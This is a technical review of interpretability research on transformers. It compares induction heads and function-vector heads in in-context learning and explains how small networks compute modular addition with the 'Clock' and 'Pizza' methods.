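In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested few-shot learning directly. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, replacing each head's output with its average. As a control, they removed random heads from the same layers. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent after ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

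| Task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| One letter, then another repeated | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Nested letters, such as "X B V B X" | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs from particular categories | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

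In a second experiment, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. With 1% of heads blocked this way, accuracy on alternating letters fell to 65.3%, so most of the accuracy lost by removing the heads came from losing the induction pattern itself. On ordinary language tasks, removing the heads took away most of the benefit of examples in the prompt.

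These results seemed to support the original hypothesis, but some of the heads might also have had another role. Two other groups had found attention heads that carry a "function vector", a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) explains that inserting the vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them. This differs from induction, in which a head retrieves a particular token from the prompt, because the function vector represents the operation to apply to the next input.

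In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's score.

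In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by this score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still related, since in most models the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores can therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Before they corrected for the overlap, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones, as in earlier studies, but removing function-vector heads did even more. They then repeated the test, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did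 about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

The exclusions do not show what a head that scores high on both measures does, so they could hide a contribution from induction. But function-vector heads mattered even without the top induction heads among them, which is hard to explain if induction accounts for most in-context learning. The choice of tasks probably matters too. Crosbie and Shutova's arbitrary labels favour a model that can find a similar example and copy its label, whereas Yin and Steinhardt used natural-language tasks, many of which require an answer that is not in the examples.

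Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the test with exclusions on three designs based on a 3-billion-parameter model: an ordinary transformer with 36 layers, one that started training with four layers and grew to 36 by copying blocks of its own layers, and one that ran a single block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads. But when the team removed a larger share of heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. How much a model relies on induction therefore depends on how its layers were produced as well as on its size.

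### Copying words and copying meanings

Whether induction heads can account for translation depends on how they are defined. The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" break into different numbers of tokens, so a model cannot translate one into the other by copying a token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models also have "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a whole word.

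The team looked for these heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Suppose a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The team ran a prompt in which "waxwing" appeared earlier and recorded each head's output just before the model had to repeat the "w". It then inserted that output into a prompt without the earlier word. If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, the head was probably carrying information about the whole word. To find ordinary token induction heads, the team used random tokens and measured the effect on the probability of the next token.

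The highest-scoring token heads and concept heads were mostly different heads. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word, where models tend to gather a word's meaning. In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. Removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Neither removal had much effect on copying ordinary English words, since the model could use either kind of head. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results for token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

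After the team removed 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly, replacing "many cases" with "many times" and leaving out a phrase. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression with the same purpose. Both models kept much of the meaning but could no longer reproduce the exact tokens.

Concept heads are related to function-vector heads but do a different job. In each of the two Llama models, one head scored highest on both measures, and the two scores were weakly correlated across all four models. The team separated the roles by moving head outputs between translation prompts. They took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt translating the Spanish for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the meaning had changed but the output language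 had not. When the team moved the outputs of function-vector heads instead, the model kept the original meaning and changed the output language.

These findings support part of Olsson and colleagues' broader idea, since models do match and copy by meaning. But heads that score poorly at copying tokens do much of this matching and copying, so evidence about literal copying does not automatically apply to it. Feucht and colleagues suggest this may be why Yin and Steinhardt found token induction heads less important for few-shot tasks.

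### Training a model to copy less, or more

Ablations show what a finished model uses, but induction heads might still be necessary earlier in training, as a step towards a better mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt found some evidence for this. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy also started to improve around when induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the idea by suppressing induction during training.

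Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did so in a model with a billion parameters. Whenever a pair of tokens reappeared in a text, they left the second token of the repeat out of the loss. These tokens stayed in the model's input, but training did not directly reward predicting them by induction. This removed 31.7% of the training targets. They called the method Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

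By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model, and the sudden change during training disappeared. After 5,000 steps, a control model trained to ignore an equal number of randomly chosen tokens copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. The choice of ignored tokens, rather than the smaller number of targets, had therefore suppressed copying.

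Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming the capital of a country. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. The team therefore also ran a version that excluded examples containing the right answer.

| Average accuracy with five examples | Normal training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
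| Correct answer may appear among the examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Correct answer never appears among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Suppressing copying barely reduced accuracy on the standard version and improved it on the stricter one. Part of the normal model's apparent few-shot ability had come from copying answers out of the prompt. Function-vector heads still developed in the Hapax model and still mattered for its few-shot performance, so they do not seem to need strong induction heads to form suddenly first. Weak induction could still play some part, since the model retained some copying ability. Both models also had low accuracy on many tasks. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, but the results might differ for larger models or harder tasks.

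Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite by training models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on natural text mixed with strings of 20 random tokens, some of which were immediately repeated. Adding these strings increased induction-head activity but did not reliably improve few-shot learning. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on the best mixture scored 24.3 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for the model trained on natural text alone. On a second set of simpler tasks, training on natural text alone gave the best results.

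Removing the top 2% of induction heads from each layer still hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, especially in the models trained only on natural text. Extra training on copying seems to have spread copying over more heads without making it more useful. This result agrees more with Crosbie and Shutova's than with Yin and Steinhardt's, although some of the removed heads may also have carried function vectors.

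For few-shot learning, the evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the original. Induction heads matter a great deal when a model can solve the task by finding a match in the prompt and copying what followed, but in larger models they do not appear to be the main mechanism when the task can't be solved this way.

### Falling loss along the text

The evidence for the hypothesis is stronger on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. In their smallest models, removing either kind had no clearly greater effect than removing random heads, unlike in the small attention-only models of the original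 study. Kapl and colleagues also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for this measure in all three of their designs.

Part of the reason is that the score subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another. If a head lowers the loss by 0.3 nats at both token 50 and token 500, removing it leaves the score unchanged, even if the head is very useful. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads appeared early in the text and then levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing as there was more earlier text to copy from. In the ordinary transformer, function-vector heads remained more important even for later tokens, although induction heads had more effect on the score.

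The same property helps explain why, in the original data, the score after the sudden change was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict every part of a text better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, well before the part of the text that the score measures. Few-shot ability improves greatly with size, so a score that barely differs between these models cannot be a good guide to it.

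The Hapax experiment shows that the score mainly measures copying. In the normally trained model, the score improved suddenly when copying emerged. In the Hapax model, it got worse during training, even though few-shot learning developed at about the usual time. Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The normal model's sudden improvement disappeared, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the Hapax model's.

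Copying is still a substantial part of predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.76 in the Hapax model, 2.67 in the normal one and 2.70 in the control that ignored random tokens. Fittschen and colleagues moved an induction circuit from a trained model into a randomly initialized one. After 30 million words of further training, the circuit alone gave the new model about 80% of the advantage of starting from the full trained network.

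When in-context learning is defined by loss, induction heads are a good explanation of the sudden improvement early in training, and they continue to help more as a text gets longer. Their share of the total benefit in a fully trained large model is less certain, because the later ablations mostly compare kinds of head rather than measure how much of that benefit each kind provides.

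## How does a small transformer add modulo 113?

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds two numbers by placing each one on several circles and adding the angles. An induction head can copy its answer from earlier in the text, but this network usually has to compute a number that isn't in the input. For example, the answer to "100 50 =" is 37.

The network is tiny, with 128 entries in its residual stream, four attention heads, a single MLP layer of 512 neurons and no layer normalisation. The team trained it for 40,000 passes through the roughly 3,800 training sums, with a weight decay of 1, a strong setting. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) reran the published weights in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* and found that the network gets all 12,769 sums right. Its average loss is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to giving the right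 answer a probability of about 0.9999998.

### The method in four steps

Write w for 2πk/113, the angle that one step covers at frequency k. For each frequency that it uses, the network does the following.

1. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). This is easy to learn, because the network has a separate embedding vector for each of the 113 numbers, so it can store any value for each one.
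2. The attention and MLP layers combine these four values into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the coordinates of the point reached by turning through both angles.
3. For each candidate answer c from 0 to 112, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other candidate.
4. The output weights add up the scores from all the frequencies, which gives the logit for c.

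Step 2 relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

(The paper misprints the first product as cos(wa) cos(wa).) Step 3 uses a third:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Step 2 is the hard one for a transformer because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and a weight matrix can only form weighted sums. Step 3 also multiplies, but cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate, so the network can store them in its weights.

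Beckmann and Queloz point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that no step has to compute a remainder, because the angles wrap around the circle.

Nanda and colleagues called the method the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Later papers usually call it the Clock.

### An example modulo 7

The method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, w is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The embeddings supply these coordinates:

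cos(5w) = −0.22, sin(5w) = −0.97

cos(4w) = −0.90, sin(4w) = −0.43

The identities then give cos(9w) = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and sin(9w) = 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 (with rounding). These are also the coordinates of the number 2, because nine steps go once around the circle and then two steps further.

The network would now score every candidate. For c = 2, the third identity gives (−0.22)² + 0.97², which is exactly 1 if the coordinates aren't rounded. For c = 3, whose coordinates are −0.90 and 0.43, it gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62. The table shows the scores for all seven candidates at each of the three frequencies available modulo 7.

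| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but candidates 1 and 3 are close behind at 0.62. At the other two frequencies, different candidates come close. When the scores from all three frequencies are added, the right answer gets 3 and every other answer gets −0.5. If these sums were the logits, the softmax would give the right answer a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.31 for frequency 1 alone.

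### Why the network uses several frequencies

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency separates the candidates much less clearly. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score cos(2π/113), about 0.9985, so the gap is only 0.0015. A higher frequency does not widen the gap, because two wrong answers always lie a 113th of a turn from the right one. At frequency 14, for example, they are the numbers 8 above and 8 below the right answer.

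Using several frequencies helps because different wrong answers score almost as high as the right one at each frequency. The next table lists a few candidates by their distance from the right answer and gives their scores at the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues' network mainly uses.

| Distance from right answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
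| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 barely distinguishes the right answer from a number 8 away, but frequency 35 gives that number almost the lowest possible score. A number 16 away scores high at both frequencies, but frequency 52 gives it a negative score. (The paper prints −0.56 for that score, apparently a slip.) With equal weight on all five frequencies, no wrong answer scores higher than the 2.59 in the bottom row, so the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one grows from 0.0015 to about 2.4.

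A network could also widen a small gap by multiplying all its scores by a large number. To reach a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the right answer's logit has to be about 16 above those of the closest wrong answers. That would mean multiplying the scores by about 10,000 with one frequency, but only by about 7 with these five. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours using the five frequencies.

Using all 56 frequencies would give the right answer a score of 56 and every other answer a score of −0.5, following the same pattern as the modulo 7 example. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that one-layer networks without attention use every available frequency, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

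### What the weights and activations show

The task is small enough that researchers can run every input and arrange the values of any neuron, attention weight or logit in a 113 by 113 grid, with a along one side and b along the other. Balcells (2024) demonstrates this with the published weights in *Grokking Modular Addition*. The values form regular, repeating patterns, the first of four lines of evidence for the account.

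A Fourier transform makes the pattern precise by expressing each grid as a combination of 12,769 components, most of which are a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b. In the logits, only 20 components were of significant size: the four products of sines and cosines from the identities, at each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues called these five the key frequencies. The embeddings also contain a sixth frequency, 31, but the rest of the network hardly uses it. In his first write-up of the project, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), Nanda said he was not sure why it was there.

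Periodic activations show that the network uses waves, but not that it combines them as the method requires, so the second line of evidence comes from the weights that turn the neurons' activations into logits. Most of the network's output passes through the MLP layer's neurons. When the team removed the connection that bypasses them, accuracy did not change. The logits are therefore roughly the product of a single 113-by-512 matrix and the neurons' activations.

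In principle, this matrix could read 113 independent quantities from the neurons. In practice it reads about ten. The team rebuilt it from just ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the part left over had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. If the account is right, the quantities that the matrix reads along these directions should be multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

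44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The first identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

The logits fit the same description. The model produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 inputs, or about 1.4 million in total. A sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with one fitted coefficient for each frequency, explained 95% of their variance.

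The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. The team fitted each neuron's activation with a formula that uses only one key frequency and combines a constant, the sine and cosine of wa and wb, and the products of these waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, this formula explained more than 85% of the variance. The neurons therefore fall into groups that each work mostly at one frequency. The group for frequency 14 has 44 neurons, and its output weights consist almost entirely of the sine and cosine of that frequency.

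No neuron needs to compute the identities cleanly by itself. In Nanda's write-up, the product terms of the first neuron, which works at frequency 42, are

36 [cos(wa) sin(wb) + sin(wa) cos(wb)] − 10 cos(wa) cos(wb) + 38 sin(wa) sin(wb)

This equals 36 sin(w(a + b)) − 24 cos(w(a + b)) + 14 cos(w(a − b)). The last term depends on the difference a − b, which is useless for finding the sum. The neuron also contains terms that depend on only one of the numbers. When the output weights combine all the neurons in a group, both kinds of term largely cancel, leaving the nearly balanced pair of coefficients in the frequency 14 example.

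### Testing the account by ablation

The fourth line of evidence comes from ablations, in which the team either deleted parts of the network or replaced them with what the account predicts.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
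| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons' activations | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions destroys the network's ability to add. Its loss rises above 4.73, the loss it would have if it gave all 113 answers the same probability. Discarding everything else the neurons compute lowers the loss, so the ten directions are sufficient as well as necessary.

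Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it. Deleting everything except 40 components belonging to the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

Deleting 12,729 of the 12,769 components makes the network better because it keeps the five useful waves in the logits and removes leftovers that have little to do with the right answer. The leftovers widen the gap between the right answer and its rivals for some sums and narrow it for others. These effects do not balance, because the loss depends exponentially on the gap. If the leftovers narrow the gap by 1 for half the sums and widen it by 1 for the rest, the loss becomes 2.72 times as large in the first half and 0.37 times as large in the second, so the average rises by 54%. Shifts of about 1.9 in each direction would be enough to account for the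 70% improvement. Such shifts are small compared with a typical gap of about 16, so the network gets every sum right with or without the leftovers.

Some of the leftovers are probably by-products of the way the neurons multiply. Others may be remains of training answers the network memorised before it learned the general method. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers hampers the general method until a late stage of training removes those answers.

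The improvements support the account, since they show that the parts it leaves out are not needed. They are very small in absolute terms, though, because the loss was already close to zero. The loss of 5.27 is a much larger effect. The tests on the neurons are better evidence of how the network computes the logits than the tests that change only the logits, because any method that produced the same logits would pass the latter. Even the tests on the neurons do not show how the neurons come to contain waves in a + b.

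### Other runs, depths and moduli

To check whether their first network was a special case, Nanda and colleagues began by training four more with the same design but different random starting weights. Each used a different set of three or four key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. A single wave in a + b again explained 93–99% of the variance in each direction. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it.

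The team then varied the training data, the number of layers, the modulus and the form of regularisation (a method of discouraging the network from merely memorising). Some networks used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay.

| Networks | Runs | Key frequencies in each | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, trained on 40–90% of the sums | 6 | 2–5 | 63.9–99.0% |
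| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84.0–91.8% |
| Modulo 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88.5–98.2% |
| Modulo 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95.2–98.5% |
| Dropout instead of weight decay | 6 | 5–9 | 71.3–89.4% |

Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network they trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used some version of the method. The fit is good in most cases, but not all. The network trained on 80% of the sums had only two key frequencies, which explained just 63.9% of the variation in its logits, although it got practically every sum right. The embeddings of the networks trained with dropout were not concentrated on a few frequencies. The team suggested that these networks had not trained for long enough, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computations.

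The sample of moduli was also narrow. Networks for modulo 53 generalised only after the team raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. Networks for modulo 401 also generalised, but the paper's summary of which networks use the method omits them.

The same method can handle multiplication. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸ modulo 113, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. A network can therefore multiply by converting each number to its exponent, adding the exponents modulo 112 and converting back. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 does this.

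Earlier work had suggested that multiplication networks needed all the frequencies and used a less interpretable method. It gave this impression because it used the ordinary Fourier transform, which orders the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. When the study used a transform suited to multiplication, the embeddings had only a few important frequencies and the neurons fell into groups. A few sharp frequencies are therefore good evidence of structure, but their absence may only mean that the transform was the wrong one.

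### How the network multiplies

Attention is one obvious place for the network to form the products in step 2, because a head multiplies values by attention weights and both can depend on the input.

At the equals sign, each head gives only 0.1–0.4% of its attention to the equals sign itself and divides the rest between a and b. The share that goes to a closely follows

A = 0.5 + α[cos(wa) − cos(wb)] + β[sin(wa) − sin(wb)]

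where α and β are constants for that head. This formula explains 98–99% of the variance in each of the four heads. To see how a product arises, suppose that β is zero and the head copies the cosine of whichever number it attends to. Its output is then

A cos(wa) + (1 − A) cos(wb) = ½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] + α[cos(wa) − cos(wb)]²

Expanding the square gives −2α cos(wa) cos(wb), one of the products needed for the identities, along with the unneeded squares of the two cosines.

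Two of the four heads work roughly like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two have attention patterns at frequency 42 with nearly opposite constants, so when one attends more to a, the other attends more to b by the same amount. They copy almost the same information, so together they add the vectors for the two numbers. The team suspected that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these heads make up for it by strengthening the signal at all five frequencies.

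The heads therefore supply products at only two of the five key frequencies. At 14, 41 and 42, the multiplication must come mainly from the neurons. Nanda wrote that he found this very surprising, because ReLU does not look like a multiplier. His write-up gives an approximation that shows how it can act as one:

ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb)

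The neuron's input is a plain sum, but its output includes a product because ReLU bends at zero. The formula only roughly approximates this output. When both cosines are 1, the neuron outputs 2.5 and the formula gives 2.53. When both are −1, the neuron outputs 0 and the formula gives −0.25.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that ReLU's even part matters, meaning the part that stays the same when the input changes sign. The study trained simpler two-layer networks with ReLU and then replaced it with other functions without retraining. Several replacements preserved accuracy, but x and x³ reduced it almost to zero. Both are odd functions, so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. ReLU is half x, which is odd, plus half the absolute value of x, which is even. The square is the simplest example of how an even part helps, since the square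 of cos(wa) + cos(wb) contains 2 cos(wa) cos(wb).

This explains how a neuron can produce a product, but not how several hundred imperfect neurons combine to give such accurate waves in a + b. Nanda and colleagues say in their paper that they fully reverse engineered the algorithm, but in a later review of his write-up, Nanda said that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand". One such detail is a group of neurons that don't belong to any frequency. They are always active, so ReLU leaves their inputs unchanged and they cannot multiply anything. Nanda did not know what they were for.

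Fuentes and colleagues tested the network's multiplication by nudging the inputs to values between the 113 numbers that it normally receives. The identities in step 2 amount to multiplying two complex numbers. If one of them is fixed, this multiplication turns a tiny circle around the other into another circle. At each of the five key frequencies, the trained network typically turned the circle into an ellipse about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide. At between 1% and 21% of the sampled points, depending on the frequency, it also reversed the direction of travel around the circle. The layer is therefore not a general-purpose multiplier, but this does not contradict the account, because the network only needs correct answers for the 113 numbers.

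Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out this gap and explains the layer in transformers that add by a different method, called the Pizza.

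## Do all networks that learn modular addition use the same method?

Networks that learn modular addition perfectly can still compute it in measurably different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found small transformers that average two points on a circle instead of adding two angles. They named this method the Pizza and called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock. Later researchers have argued that the two are versions of one algorithm, and much of the disagreement depends on which part of the network researchers compare.

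Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the 3,481 sums modulo 59. They compared an ordinary transformer with one in which they fixed every attention weight at 1. An ordinary head can multiply, but a head with fixed weights can only add up the values at the two positions, so the MLP layer has to work mainly from the sum of the two embeddings. The ordinary transformer behaved like the Clock, and the one with constant attention used the Pizza. (One sentence in the paper has them the wrong way round.)

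### Averaging two points on a circle

The Pizza begins like the Clock, with embeddings that place each number on circles at a few frequencies. It then uses the point halfway between the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between one o'clock and three o'clock lies inside the circle, in the direction of two o'clock. The table gives the midpoints for this pair and three others that add up to 4. Distances are fractions of the circle's radius, and 0 sits at twelve o'clock.

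| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | two o'clock | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | two o'clock | 0.50 |
| 6 and 10 | eight o'clock | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | none | 0 |

Two o'clock and eight o'clock are opposite ends of one line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 5 have midpoints on a different line, which points midway between two and three o'clock. Each answer has its own line, so a network can get the answer by finding the line nearest to the midpoint. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices, which give the method its name.

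The general formula follows from two identities:

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

With x = wa and y = wb, where w is again the angle of one step, halving both sums gives the midpoint:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The brackets contain a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front pulls that point towards the centre, and when it is negative it moves the point to the opposite side. To recover the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore the change of side. Absolute values do both, because

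|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

This approximation is exact at multiples of 45 degrees and never out by more than about 0.17. Applied to the midpoint's two coordinates, it gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Absolute values are easy for an MLP layer, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output weights then compute the logit for each candidate c as they do in the Clock, and the result is

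|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues prove that the factor appears in any weighted sum of the four sines and cosines that treats a and b alike. Trained networks use more terms than these two. In one MLP that Zhong's team analyzed, 44 neurons served a single circle. Yip and colleagues later explained such layers as a form of numerical integration.

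The method works poorly when this factor is small. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so w(a − b)/2 is 90 degrees in size, the factor is zero, and the midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9, so a network that receives only the midpoint cannot tell these three sums apart, although their answers are 8, 10 and 0. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but for the pairs closest to opposite the factor is only 0.027, so their scores are almost 40 times weaker than when a number is added to itself.

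Using several frequencies helps, because a pair that is almost opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others. The network with constant attention had a further remedy. Alongside each of its three main circles it had another at twice the frequency. Doubling the angles puts 1 and 7 in the same place, and the midpoint then already lies at the angle w(a + b), so the network needs no absolute values. With its sign reversed, this circle contributes

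−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

which favours the right answer most strongly when the inputs are opposite on the main circle. By the end of training these extra circles hardly mattered, since removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to tell the methods apart. One, gradient symmetry, compares how sensitive a logit is to small changes in each of the two embeddings. In the Pizza, the logit depends on the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing a's coordinates depends on b's coordinates, because the network multiplies them. They computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of sensitivities and averaged it over 100 random combinations of inputs and candidate answers.

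Distance irrelevance measures whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. The team grouped the pairs by this difference, calculated the standard deviation of the logit within each group, and divided the average of these by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means a − b accounts for almost all the variation, as the Pizza's factor predicts.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
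|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Distance irrelevance was typically 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for the Clock. When the two measures disagreed, the team used distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza and gradient symmetry only to rule out the Clock.

The clearest evidence came from reducing the embeddings to a single circle. With only one circle, the network with constant attention got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. For each of the three circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

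### When each method appears

To see what makes a network use one method or the other, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

new weight = α × ordinary weight + (1 − α) × 1

They called α the attention rate and trained networks with values between 0 and 1. Networks mostly learned the Pizza at low rates and the Clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary came at a higher rate in wider networks. The team attributed this to the linear layers, which become more capable as a network widens, while each attention weight remains a single number. Some networks fell in between, possibly because they used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

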